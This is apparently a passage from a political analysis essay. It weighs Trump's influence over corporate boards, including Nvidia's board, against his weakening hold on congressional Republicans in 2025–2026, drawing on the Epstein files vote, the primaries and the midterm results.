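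Reuters and Baker were both largely right, but about different people. A president can be strong with companies but weak with Congress in the same two weeks. Weakness in Congress may even push him toward companies, because federal agencies can still help or hurt them when his bills don't pass.

Trump's power over boards may not last, though, because it depends partly on what directors expect to happen in Washington. A year before the reinstatement, a Los Angeles Times column (2025) suggested that businesses, media companies and even judges were weighing whether it was more dangerous to cross Trump or the next administration. Its example was Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who publicly declined to give money for the White House ballroom, to which Nvidia pledged $25 million.

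By August 2026, siding with Trump was clearly risky for companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Democratic leaders were preparing to investigate companies with ties to his administration and family. Henrietta Treyz, co-founder of the research firm Veda Partners, expected Democratic committees to summon executives and endanger their companies' brands and share prices. Democrats had won control of those committees by the time Nvidia's directors voted, but the directors still sided with Trump. This is good evidence that he still had power over companies in late November.

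Over the next two years that calculation should turn against him. His promise not to enforce the law against a company holds only while he is in office, and his successor's prosecutors could still bring charges in 2029. Another large company refusing him a comparable favor in 2027 would be better evidence that his power is fading than hard questions from a senator.

### Republicans were breaking with Trump before Huang

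Republicans in Congress had defeated Trump a year before they questioned Huang. For months in 2025 he opposed a bill requiring the Justice Department to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex trafficker who died in jail in 2019. Four House Republicans joined the Democrats to sign a petition forcing a vote. On 16 November 2025, when he was certain to lose, Trump told Republicans to support the bill. The House passed it two days later by 427 to 1, and the Senate passed it without a recorded vote.

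In *Trump's grip on party he remade weakens after string of setbacks*, published by Bloomberg that week, Dennis (2025) wrote that Trump had "capitulated." Dennis judged that Trump's power to get his way with a compliant Republican Congress had stalled, and that the setbacks threatened to split the party before the midterms.

Trump changed his tone about Huang in the same way. He resisted for as long as that might work, then gave Republicans permission to do what they were already doing. Talking Points Memo treats this as a sign of how much influence he had lost since 23 November, but he had done the same over Epstein when Republicans still held both chambers of Congress. The Epstein fight also went worse for him, ending in a law he hadn't wanted, while the Huang hearing had produced only a conditional subpoena by 6 December.

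His hold on the party strengthened for a time in between. In May 2026, after Trump-endorsed Ken Paxton beat Senator John Cornyn in the Texas primary runoff, Fortune (2026) described a winning streak in Republican primaries and a "tightening grip on his party," but warned that this could make it harder for the party to win over a broader electorate that had soured on him. His power over Republican politicians was therefore greatest when their own voters were about to choose a nominee. By late November the next primaries were more than a year away. They will come in 2028, while he is still president, so some of the boldness in Congress could fade as they get closer.

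The midterms completed the collapse of Trump's standing. On 4 November the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Political Reckoning Shatters Trump’s Grip On Washington* (2026), attributed the collapse to "a dramatic miscalculation of his power to shape events." The same day Cortellessa (2026), in *Welcome to Trump’s Lame-Duck Era*, reported for TIME that aides expected "a more isolated Trump." A month later Baker reached nearly the same verdict, this time about Trump's miscalculation over Huang.

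Much of the isolation Baker describes would therefore probably have happened without Nvidia. Trump's support for Huang made some of it happen sooner, on an issue where Republicans could oppose him while sounding tougher on China than he did.
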